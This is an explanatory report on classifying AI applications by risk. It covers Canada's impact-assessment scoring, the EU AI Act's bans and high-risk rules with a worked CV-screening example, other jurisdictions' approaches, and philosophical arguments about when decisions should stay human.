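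In the example, every fault rated high-risk has an expected loss of at least £25,000, and every fault rated low-risk has a smaller one. Cox regards this separation as a minimum requirement for a usable matrix. An agency can therefore trust the matrix to tell the worst faults from the mildest, but not to decide the order in which to repair those in between.

### Who chooses the weights

Which chatbot ranks as riskier can depend on how much each factor counts, and better arithmetic can't settle that. With equal weights, the eviction chatbot averages 6 out of 10 and the second chatbot 5. If reliability counts for 60% and the other two factors for 20% each, the eviction chatbot drops to 4 and ranks as the safer of the two. Testing can measure how often a chatbot is wrong, but it can't determine how many correct answers would make up for a family losing its home.

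Canada's weights contain such judgements too. The questions about the data a system uses are worth slightly more than the questions about its impact on people. The 50% boundary is also a choice. At 45%, the project that scored 49.3% would need a human decision. Staff would decide more cases, and the government would have to hire more of them or accept longer waits.

Defenders of crude levels can accept all this and still prefer them to the alternatives, because an official without training in statistics can use them and two officials who give the same answers get the same result. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues present this consistency as a main advantage of their protocol, because a regulator can later reconstruct how the organisation reached its decision. They add that two analysts might still give different answers about the same job, and nobody has measured how often this happens. An official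 who judges case by case also gives weights to the factors, but no one else can dispute those weights because they are unstated.

People can correct the weights only if they can see them. Canada publishes its scoring rules, and the team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). The published results include the raw, mitigation and current scores, so readers can tell when a project falls below Level III only because of the deduction for mitigation.

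## How laws sort AI applications by risk

The EU's AI Act sets risk levels mostly through lists, whereas Canada uses a questionnaire. Lawmakers decided in advance which uses are dangerous, so a provider finds its system's level by looking up what the system is for. This makes the level easier to predict, but the result depends heavily on how the lists are worded and whether the provider reads them honestly.

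### The levels of the AI Act

| Level | Examples | Legal effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, "nudification" apps | Ban | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the newest bans |
| High-risk because of a listed use | CV screening, credit scoring | Duties for providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Duties for providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
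| Transparency duties | Chatbots, AI-generated video | Tell people, or mark the content | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No duties specific to the use | – |

The levels can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants may be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is AI. The European Parliament's description of the bottom level as unregulated is nearly right, but other laws still apply there, and anyone who provides or professionally uses AI must take steps to help their staff understand it.

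*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, postponing the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. One reason was that European standards bodies had missed deadlines for technical standards in April and August 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the delay did not affect the transparency duties, although providers whose content generators were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

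Systems already on sale before the deadline get even more time. If a CV-screening tool first goes on sale in November 2027, the provider can keep selling new copies after the December deadline without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exception spares companies from redoing finished products, but it also gives them a reason to delay a redesign that would make an old product safer.

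The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main guide to where the risk levels begin and end. The Commission published it on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. The law firm William Fry notes in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that industry got the guidance it had asked for in the same week that the deadlines moved. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published one by early December.

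The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to use them as a starting point, so a provider that disagrees with them should have its reasons in writing.

### What the Act prohibits

The amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has banned the following since February 2025:

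- harmful manipulation through subliminal or deceptive techniques
- harmful exploitation of people's age, disability, or social or economic situation
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits
- building face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
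- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as facial images, to deduce a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent serious threats or locate suspects in serious crimes

Small differences in use can move the same technology from one risk level to another. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the picture in her passport is not on the high-risk list. If the gate also compares her face with a criminal database, the European Commission considers it high-risk. A police search of recorded footage is also high-risk, while a live search of a public square is illegal unless an exception applies.

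The newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The Commission's overview of the Act lists both together as one of nine banned practices.

A provider breaks this ban if it offers a system intended for such material. It also breaks the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that makes a travel poster with an image generator that lacks adequate safeguards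 does not break the ban, but the generator's provider may.

Of two image generators with the same capabilities, one can therefore be banned and the other allowed, depending on how well their providers have protected them. Elsewhere in the Act, the quality of a provider's safety work normally doesn't affect the risk level.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before it goes on sale. Under the 2026 amendment, software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, for example, software that decides when the doors may close would be a safety component, but software that predicts the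 morning rush probably would not.

The second route is a list called Annex III, which covers eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and management of workers
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

The annex covers only specific uses within each of these areas. Under employment, it covers recruitment, but not advertisements that present a company as a pleasant place to work without offering a job. Under essential services, it covers credit scores for individuals, but not for companies.

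The Act does not ban high-risk systems, but using one may still break data protection or discrimination law. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act.

### Classifying a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads the CVs sent in for a job, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the top 20. The provider would classify it as follows.

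1. **Is it an AI system?** The tool works out from the CVs how to score people, so it fits the Act's definition. Not every program that sorts CVs would.
2. **Does the Act prohibit it?** Nothing in the description matches a banned practice.
3. **What is its intended purpose?** The answer comes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. All of them describe choosing applicants for interview.
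4. **Is that purpose in Annex III?** Yes. The annex lists recruitment and selection, and specifically mentions analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates.
5. **Does one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?** The exemptions are for systems that don't materially influence a decision.
   - *A narrow procedural task*, such as converting files or finding duplicates. Scoring applicants involves judging them, so this doesn't apply.
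   - *Improving the result of a completed human activity*, such as polishing a finished text. Nobody has assessed the applicants yet.
   - *Detecting patterns in past decisions*, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. The tool assesses new applicants.
   - *A preparatory task*, such as indexing or searching. The tool goes further, because it produces an evaluation of each case.
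6. **Does it profile people?** Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Scoring someone's suitability for a job fits this definition. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four exemptions.

The tool is therefore high-risk. Each case in the next table is the same tool with one change. Most of the results follow examples in the draft guidelines.

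| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter must confirm every score | High-risk | The purpose is still to evaluate applicants |
| It labels CVs "useful" or "less useful" instead of scoring them | High-risk | The label is still a judgement |
| It only puts degrees and past jobs into a searchable database | Exempt | It organises information without evaluating anyone |
| It only checks lawyers' bar membership against an official register | Exempt | This is a narrow procedural task |
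| It only looks for bias in anonymised past hiring decisions | Exempt | It detects patterns after people have decided |
| It audits past decisions and also evaluates each recruiter's personal traits | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| It only helps applicants improve their own CVs | Not on the list | The employer has no control over it |
| It also infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Probably prohibited | The ban on reading emotions at work probably extends to recruitment |

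The distinction behind the database exemption is less clear than it looks. The European Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs so that recruiters can search them, but treats as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist of matching people. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for ten years of experience also gets a list of matching people. If the exempt tool misreads 2% of 1,000 CVs and records 12 years of experience as 2, that search could miss up to 20 applicants, just as a low score could exclude them.

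The best argument for the distinction is that a recruiter who searches a database chooses an exact filter and knows what it does, while a matching tool may determine what counts as similar. This difference in who makes the judgement is real, but it doesn't protect the applicants whose CVs the tool misread. The draft also says the database tool performs a narrow procedural task, but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks. Either exemption gives the same result, but a final version should say which one applies.

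A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter sets the required qualifications and it only drafts the text. If the tool chooses the qualifications, it is high-risk because it influences who can get the job.

### Human reviewers and linked systems

Having a recruiter oversee the first tool doesn't lower its risk level, because the tool's purpose stays the same. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If that oversight also removed a system from the high-risk level, a provider could avoid the other high-risk duties by meeting this one.

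In practice, a recruiter who gets a list of 20 from 1,000 applications may also never see the other 980. The European Commission similarly says that background-check software can push applicants to the bottom of the pile before anyone reads their files.

Human involvement can still be evidence of what the tool does. If recruiters read every CV in full and the software only corrects the spelling in their finished notes, this helps show that the software's task is minor. The exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions also requires proper human review, in which the reviewer looks again at the original evidence as well as the software's findings.

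A provider might try to qualify for an exemption by splitting the tool into parts. One program could extract each applicant's work history, another could compare it with the job description, and a third could sort the results. The first and third might look procedural on their own. Under the draft guidelines, authorities would judge all three together, because their combined output influences who gets an interview. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A program that only finds a free hour for the interview can remain exempt if it is separable and doesn't feed into the assessment.

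This prevents an obvious way to evade the rules, but it can make a component's risk level depend on what someone else connects to it. A firm that sells only a CV reader may not know that an employer has linked it to a ranking program. The Act deals with part of this problem by shifting a provider's duties to an employer that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk.

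Since the 2026 amendment, the Act has specified that the original provider must help in such cases by supplying adequate technical documents, revealing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. The provider need not do any of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

### General-purpose systems

A general-purpose chatbot can screen CVs even if its provider never designed it for that. To classify such a system, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents it. If the instructions, terms and advertising describe a system for almost any task and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and foreseeable.

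To keep a chatbot out of the high-risk level, the provider has to describe the limits on its use clearly and consistently in all its materials, not just in the terms of service. If the terms forbid using the chatbot for recruitment but the provider's website suggests the prompt "Rank these ten CVs", the chatbot would count as high-risk because the website promotes the forbidden use.

If the provider does this and a recruiter pastes in 50 CVs anyway, the employer may have changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. A small business could unknowingly take on duties written for software companies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when responsibility shifts, and they should make clear who is responsible in this case.

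### How the list can grow

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object. To compare the risks, Article 7 of the Act tells the Commission to consider:

- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it or are likely to
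- what data it uses and how much, especially sensitive data
- how independently it acts, and whether a human can override it
- harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about such harm
- how severe the harm could be, and whether it would affect many people or one group disproportionately
- dependence, meaning how far people rely on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out
- imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected, or their vulnerability because of age, knowledge, status or circumstances
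- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- the size and likelihood of the benefits
- whether existing law already prevents the harm or offers effective redress other than compensation

The criteria have no weights, so the Commission has to judge how they combine. Under the reversibility criterion, however, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A provider of benefits software could not argue that wrongful fraud accusations are easily reversible because the agency can refund the money later.

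When lawmakers set the risk level for a kind of system, they can consider how much control people usually have over it, including the power to override it. Once a use is listed, however, a provider can't lower its product's risk level or exempt it by showing that a human can override it.

The European Commission must review the high-risk list every year, but it can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas. The companion chatbot that the grieving lawyer talks to every night is probably already high-risk if it infers her mood from her voice, because it then recognises emotions from biometric data. Inferring her mood from what she types wouldn't make it high-risk, because the Commission does not treat typed text as biometric data. A companion that only exchanges text doesn't obviously belong to any of the eight areas, so the Commission might not be able to add it even with strong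 evidence of harm, dependence and imbalance of power. Only new legislation could create a ninth area.

### Factors that don't decide the level

Except under the nudification ban, a system's reliability has almost no effect on its risk level. A CV-screening tool is high-risk whether it ranks people well or at random. The provider must address reliability after classification, by identifying and reducing risks throughout the system's life, training the system on suitable data, and testing it against thresholds chosen beforehand.

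A provider's transparency does not change the risk level of its application. A CV-screening tool gets the same level whether its provider publishes everything about it or very little, and either way the provider must prepare technical documents and give deployers the information they need. The classification also does not depend on whether the developer is honest. The law relies on written records, registration and penalties instead.

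Vulnerability affects the risk levels more because it is one of the criteria for adding uses to the list and the subject of one of the bans. Once a use is listed, its level doesn't depend on how vulnerable a particular tool's users are. The provider must still consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

The Act therefore sorts applications mainly by how much harm a use could do, and addresses the probability of harm mostly through the duties that follow. This avoids the problem with Canada's deduction for safeguards. It also makes sense that a provider can't avoid testing by claiming its system is reliable, since the tests are meant to check that claim. The drawback is that an excellent tool used by a bakery with eight applicants gets the same risk level as a poor one used by an agency with 800,000.

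### South Korea, Colorado, the US government and the UK

Other countries would treat the same CV-screening tool differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest to the EU's law. It lists fields in which AI can be "high-impact", including hiring, lending and health care, but has no category of banned uses. A company must check whether its own system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm the result. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

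Colorado's 2024 law defines high-risk systems by the decisions they affect. It covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance or credit. The CV-screening tool would easily qualify. But the state postponed the law before it took effect, and in 2026 legislators considered a narrower replacement planned to start in January 2027. The 2024 version is therefore more useful as an example of this approach than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

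The US federal policy on "high-impact AI", which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies only to federal agencies. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. As in the EU, human oversight doesn't automatically take a system out of this category. Some uses count as high-impact by default, but an agency can decide otherwise if it documents why. A federal department that screens job applicants with AI would have to consider the policy, while a private employer would not.

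The UK has no general risk levels for AI. Existing regulators apply existing law in their own fields, so an employer using an AI tool must comply with equality and data protection law. Nobody has to decide whether the tool is high-risk, which avoids arguments about categories but also means that no rule classifies it as dangerous before somebody complains.

### Fixed lists and self-classification

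A fixed list will always include some harmless systems, perhaps the bakery's tool, and miss some dangerous ones, perhaps the text-only companion chatbot. The exemptions are just as rigid. A system that meets one is free of the high-risk duties even if some risk remains, because the Act requires no further check of whether it could do significant harm.

Lists are useful because people can plan around them. A company can look up a product's risk level before building it, and the answer should be the same in all 27 member states. Providers also can't get a lower level by giving an optimistic estimate of their error rate. A case-by-case assessment would fit each application better in principle, but the provider would usually write it, and it would involve more guesses that nobody else can check.

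That argument supports the list more than it supports self-classification. Under the Act, the provider decides whether an exemption applies. Suppose the high-risk duties would cost a provider €300,000, and a false claim of exemption would cost it €2 million if an authority found out. Cheating would save money on average if the chance of getting caught was below 15%. An honest provider might also make a mistake, because a phrase like "materially influence" is vague enough that it could easily be read in the provider's own favor.

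The Act has some protection against this. A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the written assessment, order changes and impose penalties. The 2026 amendment kept the registration but dropped the requirement to include a short summary of the provider's reasons. The European Union justified the simpler form as more proportionate. The change saves very little work, since the provider must write the full assessment anyway, and it makes it harder for job applicants, journalists and competitors to notice when a provider's reasons are weak.

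Approving every exemption in advance would be expensive, and most claims about interview calendars and duplicate files are probably true. A cheaper improvement would be to resume publishing the reasons and check a random sample of claims in the areas where mistakes do the most harm. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% would make cheating unprofitable.

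## Arguments for keeping a decision human

An application's risk level determines which safeguards it needs, but not whether a person should make the decision. According to *The right to human decision*, political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to have a human review important decisions and make the final choice. But Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that no jurisdiction had clearly justified such a right.

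### The flawless-machine test

One way to sort the arguments for keeping a decision human is to ask whether they would still hold if the machine never made a mistake. Those that would can support a permanent rule, while the others can still be good reasons to keep a person in charge today, but someone has to check them again whenever the machines improve.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that some psychiatrists took it for the beginning of automated therapy. He gave two kinds of reasons. One was that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so nobody should yet give computers tasks that require wisdom. That reason would no longer apply if someone found out how.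 His other reason was that computers should not replace people in roles that depend on respect, understanding and love between humans, which could hold however capable the computer is.

The test works better for some decisions than for others. When software looks for a tumour, a biopsy can show whether it made a mistake. A flawless parole decision is much harder to define, because people who agree on every fact about a prisoner can still disagree about releasing him. For such decisions, anyone applying the test has to imagine a machine that always reaches the conclusion the best human experts would reach.

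### Unfamiliar cases

The most common argument is about errors.

1. AI systems make more mistakes on cases unlike those in their training data.
2. Some of the people affected by a decision have unusual cases.
3. A human would recognise those cases and handle them better.

People can notice relevant facts that a formula leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Huq retells a real case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it.

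The third premise is the weak one, because people who may override a formula tend to see too many exceptions. Huq cites a study in which probation officers' overrides of a risk tool made its predictions less accurate overall, and a second study of US probation officers with a similar result. The officers may well have corrected the tool's predictions in some unusual cases, but they introduced more errors in ordinary ones. Both studies are about fairly simple scoring tools in criminal justice, so they don't show that a doctor's or a teacher's overrides would do equally badly.

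A flawless machine would have the information about the leg, so this argument fails the test. For now, it supports keeping a decision human when the person deciding has relevant information that the system lacks. Sometimes letting the people affected add the missing facts would be enough.

### Judgements that nobody can check

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that people should never delegate *evaluations* to machines. An evaluation is a value judgement, such as "this prisoner deserves another chance". He gives four reasons.

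1. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates.
2. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires.
3. Machines should not be in a position to change human values, and evaluating would put them there.
4. People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which present AI cannot supply.

The first reason to keep a decision human is that there may be no independent way to check the software's answers. A hospital can check a tumour detector against biopsies, but an employer has no similar test for software that rates applicants as good or bad colleagues. If the ratings match the managers' opinions, that doesn't show that either is correct.

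Some researchers try to measure how well AI models evaluate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. But people have to supply the correct scores for such a test, so a perfect result would show only that a model agrees with them. A stronger objection to Robbins's argument is that human evaluations are just as hard to check. Nobody knows how often a parole board is right about what prisoners deserve, so Robbins needs his other reasons to explain why people may evaluate and machines may not.

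Formosa and Ryan object to Robbins's hostility to moral machines, in a reply to an earlier paper he wrote with Aimee van Wynsberghe. They argue that robots working among people will need moral skills, so developers should continue to build such skills responsibly. Their argument is convincing for a care robot, which has to treat a patient's refusal of medicine as more than an obstacle, but less so for a machine that decides who deserves prison.

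The fourth reason looks weaker now that language models readily list considerations for and against a decision. But earlier research on their explanations showed that the considerations they list may not be the ones that produced the answer.

The third reason is the most likely to hold even if the machine is flawless. In *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) warns that people who hand over moral judgements lose control over moral decision-making in general, as well as over the case at hand. Even if a machine's judgements perfectly matched those of today's experts, later generations could also be stuck with today's values if few people still questioned them.

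Another, simpler argument is that AI is bad at judgement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They point out that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers by AI agents. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

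Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that models carry over some of what they learn from easily checked tasks. He acknowledges that conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

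If Todd is right, a rule that rests on AI's poor judgement will be out of date within a few years. Even if AI's judgement stays poor for longer, that is a reason to wait and see. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat it as a reason to leave everything as it is, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Robbins's argument would still apply if a model became excellent at evaluating, because people would have trouble confirming it.

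Under his argument, the evaluation itself is strictly human-only, but AI may supply the facts behind it. For example, a parole board could see an estimate of a prisoner's risk, but not a recommendation to release him. The decision as a whole is then reserved for humans, with a limit on the kind of advice the software may give.

### Skills that people stop using

Some people would keep a decision human so that humans don't forget how to make it.

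1. People lose skills that they stop using.
2. They will still need those skills.
3. Keeping the decision human is the best way to preserve them.

Some evidence supports the first premise. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

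The usual reason for people to stay skilled at making decisions is that someone must take over when the system fails. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a reason that would apply even to a flawless system. People who have to punish others keep asking whether the punishments are right, she argues, and they stop asking if a machine does it for them. They may also feel less responsible for their society. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy needs every adult to help form the values people live by. She argues from principle and offers no measurements. However, most citizens have never sentenced anyone, and they seem to maintain their moral skills by voting, raising children and arguing with their neighbours.

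The third premise is doubtful in either version. Pilots practise manual landings in simulators, and a hospital could have its doctors read one scan in ten without help. Suppose AI finds 95% of tumours and doctors find 85%. For every 1,000 tumours, doctors who read all the scans would miss 100 more than the AI. If they read a tenth of the scans, they would miss only ten more than the AI, and the hospital could catch most of those by running the AI on the same scans afterwards. The argument therefore supports regular practice, but not a strictly human-only task or a reserved decision.

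### Someone to hold responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. The argument goes roughly like this.

1. Someone should be responsible when a decision does serious harm.
2. People are responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
3. Nobody fully controls or foresees what a learning machine will do, and the machine can't be responsible itself.

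If all three are true, nobody will be accountable for some serious harms. Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument against autonomous weapons in 2007. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that AI agents that already advise patients and write legal documents raise a similar problem, because nobody can simply take back a wrong output.

The second premise often doesn't hold in law. Employers can be liable for accidents their drivers cause, even if they hired and trained the drivers carefully. A legislature could likewise make deployers liable for whatever their AI systems decide. That would compensate the victims, although some also want to know who did wrong. The third premise also has a gap, since a manager who can't predict a system can still be to blame for choosing to use it.

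Adding a human doesn't always help. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning about "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. For example, a hospital may blame a system's mistake on the junior doctor who clicked "confirm".

The original argument fails the flawless-machine test, because a flawless machine causes no wrongful harms to blame anyone for. Susienka notes that the debate has mostly been about errors and bad outcomes. A different kind of responsibility remains, in which someone stands behind a decision even when it is correct. Some people would gladly give this up, such as a doctor with one donor liver and two dying patients, who might prefer a system to choose between them. Susienka thinks carrying this burden is part of what the doctor owes the patients.

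### Being judged by someone who understands

Her main argument is about dignity, and she means it to hold even if human experts would agree with every decision the AI makes.

1. Everyone deserves *recognition respect*, the respect due to a person simply as a moral agent.
2. When someone with a duty to a person, such as her judge or doctor, faces a life-changing decision about her, this respect requires a moral agent to understand what is at stake, endorse the decision and bear its weight.
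3. AI can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

A plan in Nevada illustrates the second premise. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how the state intended to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The AI would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign the decision unless they disagreed, in which case they would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

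Five minutes is enough time for a referee to sign a ruling but hardly enough to weigh it. Disagreeing with the system takes more work and invites an investigation. Susienka holds that passing on a system's conclusion without making it one's own gives the claimant less than they deserve. But a referee could sign 36 rulings in the three hours that one used to take, and people without a job need their benefits quickly.

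Huq disputes the second premise. In a busy court or welfare office, an official may rank people within minutes, discuss their failings in front of strangers, or simply dislike them. An impersonal machine might humiliate them less. He also suspects that wanting a human to decide is a matter of taste, and that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to the next generation.

His description fits many real hearings. A judge who gets through 90 cases in six hours spends an average of four minutes on each. But this shows only that hurried officials also fail to give people the respect they deserve. The obvious remedy is more time, but governments often refuse to pay for it, which leaves a choice between a bad hearing and a machine. Susienka accepts that someone who has suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't stop them. So her argument is best read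 as supporting a human decision that the person affected can decline.

She weakens her case by adding that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. A patient who hears that 90% of people survive an operation learns something useful about her own chances. Human judges also generalise from defendants they have seen before. The three premises don't need this claim, because they are about who takes responsibility for the decision, not the method used to make it.

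A related argument is that only a human can give real reasons. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, whom Willison (2025) quotes, says that a judge can't base a decision on an approximation of earlier cases she doesn't know. Bryson doesn't object to software that finds real, well-documented cases, so her argument supports reserving only the decision for a human.

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) doubts that human reasons are as complete as this argument assumes. Judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do even when they know all the facts, which Cox calls *normative uncertainty*. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that she ought to detain a man and a 40% chance that she ought to release him. On some scale of moral badness, she rates wrongly releasing him 3 and wrongly detaining him 10. The expected badness is 4 (0.4 × 10) if she detains him and 1.8 (0.6 × 3) if she releases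 him, so she sensibly releases him. Her written opinion will probably set out the case for release, although she thinks that case is more likely wrong than right.

Even an honest and careful judge can therefore give an explanation that doesn't match her reasoning, which is the usual complaint about AI. Cox's argument removes one advantage that humans seemed to have over AI. It doesn't affect Susienka's point, since the judge still understood what prison would mean for the man and took responsibility for the choice.

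The dignity argument supports reserving a decision for a human when the stakes are very high and someone already has a duty to the person affected. It is compatible with AI advice, as long as the human really considers the case.

### Power over citizens

Another argument starts from the state's power to imprison people, tax them or take away their children.

1. The state may use force against citizens only if the people who wield that force answer to them.
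2. A machine can't answer to citizens, who have no way to vote it out, prosecute it or question its conscience.
3. When a machine has the final say in a case, no answerable person has exercised the power.

The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan argued in 1998 that the law's claim to citizens' allegiance rests on letting them take part in legal proceedings as morally responsible equals. Huq is unconvinced, but he admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response.

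Opponents can deny the third premise. Officials choose the system, test it and set its thresholds, and they can answer for the results as a whole. Legislatures also change people's rights without giving each person a hearing. With a speed camera, for example, the legislature has already set the limit and the fine, so there is nothing left to decide. But a law that tells officials to detain "dangerous" people leaves much undecided. If software determines what "dangerous" means in each case, no elected official has made that choice.

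A flawless machine may even make the problem worse, because it would apply an unjust law without exception. Susienka mentions juries that acquit a defendant because they think the law is wrong, and people who refused to obey the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. Full automation would leave no official or juror who could refuse. But human discretion protects citizens only if enough of the people who have it are decent. All-white juries in the American South, for example, used theirs to acquit white men who had murdered Black people.

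This argument supports a reserved decision where the state uses serious force and the law leaves room for judgement. It supports neither a reserved decision nor a human-only task for speeding tickets, although a driver should still be able to contest a ticket from a faulty camera.

### Mercy and care

Weizenbaum's second reason belongs to a family of arguments about acts that matter because of who does them.

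1. Some acts are valuable partly because a person freely chooses to do them for someone else.
2. A machine that produces the same result makes no such choice.
3. The lost value is important enough to keep the act human.

Mercy is one reason to keep a decision human. A judge who is moved by a prisoner's dying child may release the prisoner early. If software took 10% off the sentence of every prisoner with a dying child, that might be a good policy, but it would be a new sentencing rule rather than mercy.

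Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, so mercy can't be the basis of a right to a human decision. He adds that mercy is increasingly rare even in criminal justice. This is a good objection to a *right*, but a government can have reason to preserve something nobody is entitled to, such as a public park. It could keep people in charge of sentencing because it thinks a justice system with no room for mercy would be worse.

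The third premise is harder to defend for caregiving. A man who needs help getting to the toilet at night may prefer a robot to a nurse, especially if the nurse will take an hour to arrive. He loses some human contact but gains some privacy. The argument shows that automation involves a loss here, but the patient may think it is small. The argument supports reserving a task strictly for humans only where the personal act is the whole point, as with an apology or a wedding vow.

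### Huq's case for the better decision

Anyone who keeps a decision human also has to defend the mistakes humans will make. Huq argues against a general right to a human decision in three main steps.

1. What matters most is how many people the whole system treats wrongly, and who they are.
2. For many predictions that officials make in large numbers, machines make fewer errors.
3. Letting a human revise the machine's decisions usually adds errors.

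He concludes that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protections for privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes a broader right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

One study that Huq cites estimated that software could halve the share of repeat offenders among released domestic violence defendants, from 20% to 10%. For every 1,000 people released, that would be 100 fewer repeat offenders, and many of their victims would have been women and children. The reduction would be less impressive if the software achieved it by keeping far more people in jail.

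Human judges also disagree with one another a great deal. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. According to one study, differences between judges then doubled, and a defendant could get six more months just for being assigned a harsher judge. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective program that predicted which homes had defective water pipes. People went back to choosing where to dig and found defective pipes far less often, so some families presumably waited longer for safe water.

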